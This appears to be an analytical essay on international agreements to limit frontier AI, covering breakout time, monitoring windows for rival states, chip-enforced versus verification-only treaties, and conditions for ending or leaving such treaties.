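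Members could also lower the permitted level of AI as a secret advance becomes easier. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes this idea from the former Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The post proposes limiting AI to a level from which a skilled team would need two to three years to reach dangerous AI. If a leaked method shortened that time, members would destroy the weights of their strongest models and fall back to weaker ones. But they could not fall back below the best open-weight models, because anyone might have a copy. Governments would also have to give up models that businesses already relied on.

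### Why a close rival leaves less time

A follower that depends on copying slows down as it approaches a paused leader, but one with plenty of compute does not. If two countries have equally capable models, either would be ahead as soon as it started cheating. Gan therefore measures their window by how long a head start a country would need to gain a decisive advantage.

| Rival | Window at the start in months | Last month in which the pause holds |
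|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of its progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal, if a 12-month head start is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal, if a six-month head start is decisive | 6.0 | Never |

A close rival is therefore the state that members most need to include, but also the hardest to trust once it joins. Deterring a follower with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the window needed would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement with that follower could begin. Governments that want to include a close rival should invest in verification before negotiating, rather than assume that membership will make up for weak inspections.

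The offer most likely to attract China is a common ceiling, which would let it catch up with the United States. But Gan's window would become shorter as the gap between the two narrowed. Keeping China behind would leave more time to respond but give it less reason to sign.

An unequal division of benefits also weakens the agreement. If the leader could expect to win 60% of the control in a race, and the agreement preserved that share, the follower would gain less by cooperating. The pause would then hold only until month 2.9 instead of month 18.9. A leader that wants a long pause may have to promise the follower a larger share than the follower could win at its present strength.

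### Whether chips should enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two kinds of agreement in *Part III* of their study of flexHEGs, which are sealed security devices for AI chips. In the first, the hardware only verifies what states do, and a state that discovers a violation can immediately abandon the limits too. In the second, the chips enforce a set of rules, such as blocking any training run above a certain size, and accept new rules only when enough members have signed them.

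Their model sets the value of an agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If winning is worth *W*, an uncontrolled race has a probability *P* of catastrophe, and the first state to defect wins with probability *q* if there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable when

*W*(1 − *P*)*q* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state will defect only if it expects a better than 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56%. Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because a state that considers defeat less bad than catastrophe would have less to lose by racing.

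Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements that only verify compliance would probably be more stable than agreements that enforce it, although enforcement seems safer because no state can just walk away. Under enforcement, if one state secretly found a way to unlock its chips, the others would still be bound by the rules, and the cheat could refuse to sign the changes that would free them. Its chance of winning could be much higher than under a verification-only agreement, where the others could respond at once.

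Enforced rules would be better than verification if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, since a response would then come too late. Aarne and Petrie do not find this plausible at present. However, their preference for verification assumes that states discover violations quickly. In Gan's example, the least monitoring that deters cheating takes an average of 31 months to detect a violation. That delay would give a cheating state a long head start, even if everyone else's chips were then unlocked.

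Verified agreements can also collapse suddenly, because every member still has chips that it could switch to banned training, including any it added during the agreement.

Plan A's remedy is to destroy the new data centers. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to avoid relying on each government to destroy its own. Each government could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers. Or each could build its new data centers in a third country, such as Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China, so that its rival could destroy them without attacking its homeland. But a state with a secret cluster could use its kill switch first and begin the race with its rival's chips disabled.

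### How an agreement should end

Open withdrawal is less dangerous when a treaty gives states an orderly way to end or loosen it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight treaties or groups of treaties on weapons and the environment. None listed conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a state could leave early.

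Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit the computing power used in training, while weaker states remain outside. Members could then raise the limit gradually instead of ending the agreement all at once. Finke grades several conditions for doing so:

| Condition for raising the limit | How well it tracks the danger | How easy it is to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High |
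| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High |
| Safety research and society's defenses improve enough | High | Medium |

A period without incidents would be weak evidence that the limit could safely be raised, because AI that is safe under the limit might not be safe above it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also stage an incident. A joint project would let any state whose participation was required hold up the whole agreement.

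Progress on safety is the most relevant condition, but it is easy to misjudge. In one case that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

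This lets governments sign before settling the hardest scientific question, but five years is much longer than an agreement could last in Gan's example. Members could review their inspections every year without reopening the whole treaty. They would also need a way to settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that the plan explains how each government would monitor the other and threaten its compute but includes no actual decision procedures.

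If an agreement has a fixed end date, developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race. But in Gan's model, a late secret advance gains little if the leader will restart before the cheater can catch up. An end date therefore discourages cheating near the end only if the leader is ready to resume.

### An exit clause tied to an outsider

Finke would let a member withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for example if an outsider obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and started building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members could leave before the outsider finished. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Wider membership could therefore make the agreement harder to leave, as well as removing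 a competitor.

Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not keep a determined state in the treaty. International law sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, and Finke thinks an outsider's unexpected progress might qualify. That argument would be harder to make if the negotiators had plainly discussed the possibility. In Finke's scenario, a great power would stay in the treaty mainly to protect its reputation.

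An exit clause means members don't have to choose between breaking their promise and letting an outsider overtake them. It could also make governments that fear being overtaken more willing to join. The AI Futures Project's plan for a domestic American slowdown has the same protection, since it would relax its risk limit if China accelerated.

But a clause like this lets events outside the agreement end it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defenses and allowed either country to withdraw over extraordinary events. The United States left in 2002, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, none of which were parties to the treaty. The next day, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear weapons.

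An AI agreement could unravel faster, because a member that stayed paused after another left would soon fall behind. Suppose the agreement lets members leave once an outsider is within ten months of the frontier. If one intelligence agency estimates the gap at eight months and another at 14, a member that wants to race can cite the first estimate, and its partners can call the withdrawal a pretext. Even if they believe it is sincere, they will probably have to resume development too. A member could also create an excuse to leave by letting chips reach a friendly outsider.

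A narrower clause would raise the limit for all members on the same day, by just enough to keep them ahead of the outsider. This would remove the advantage of leaving first, but the members would still have to agree on how close the outsider was. If the outsider kept advancing, the members would have to keep raising the limit, and the agreement would slow them only as much as their lead allowed.
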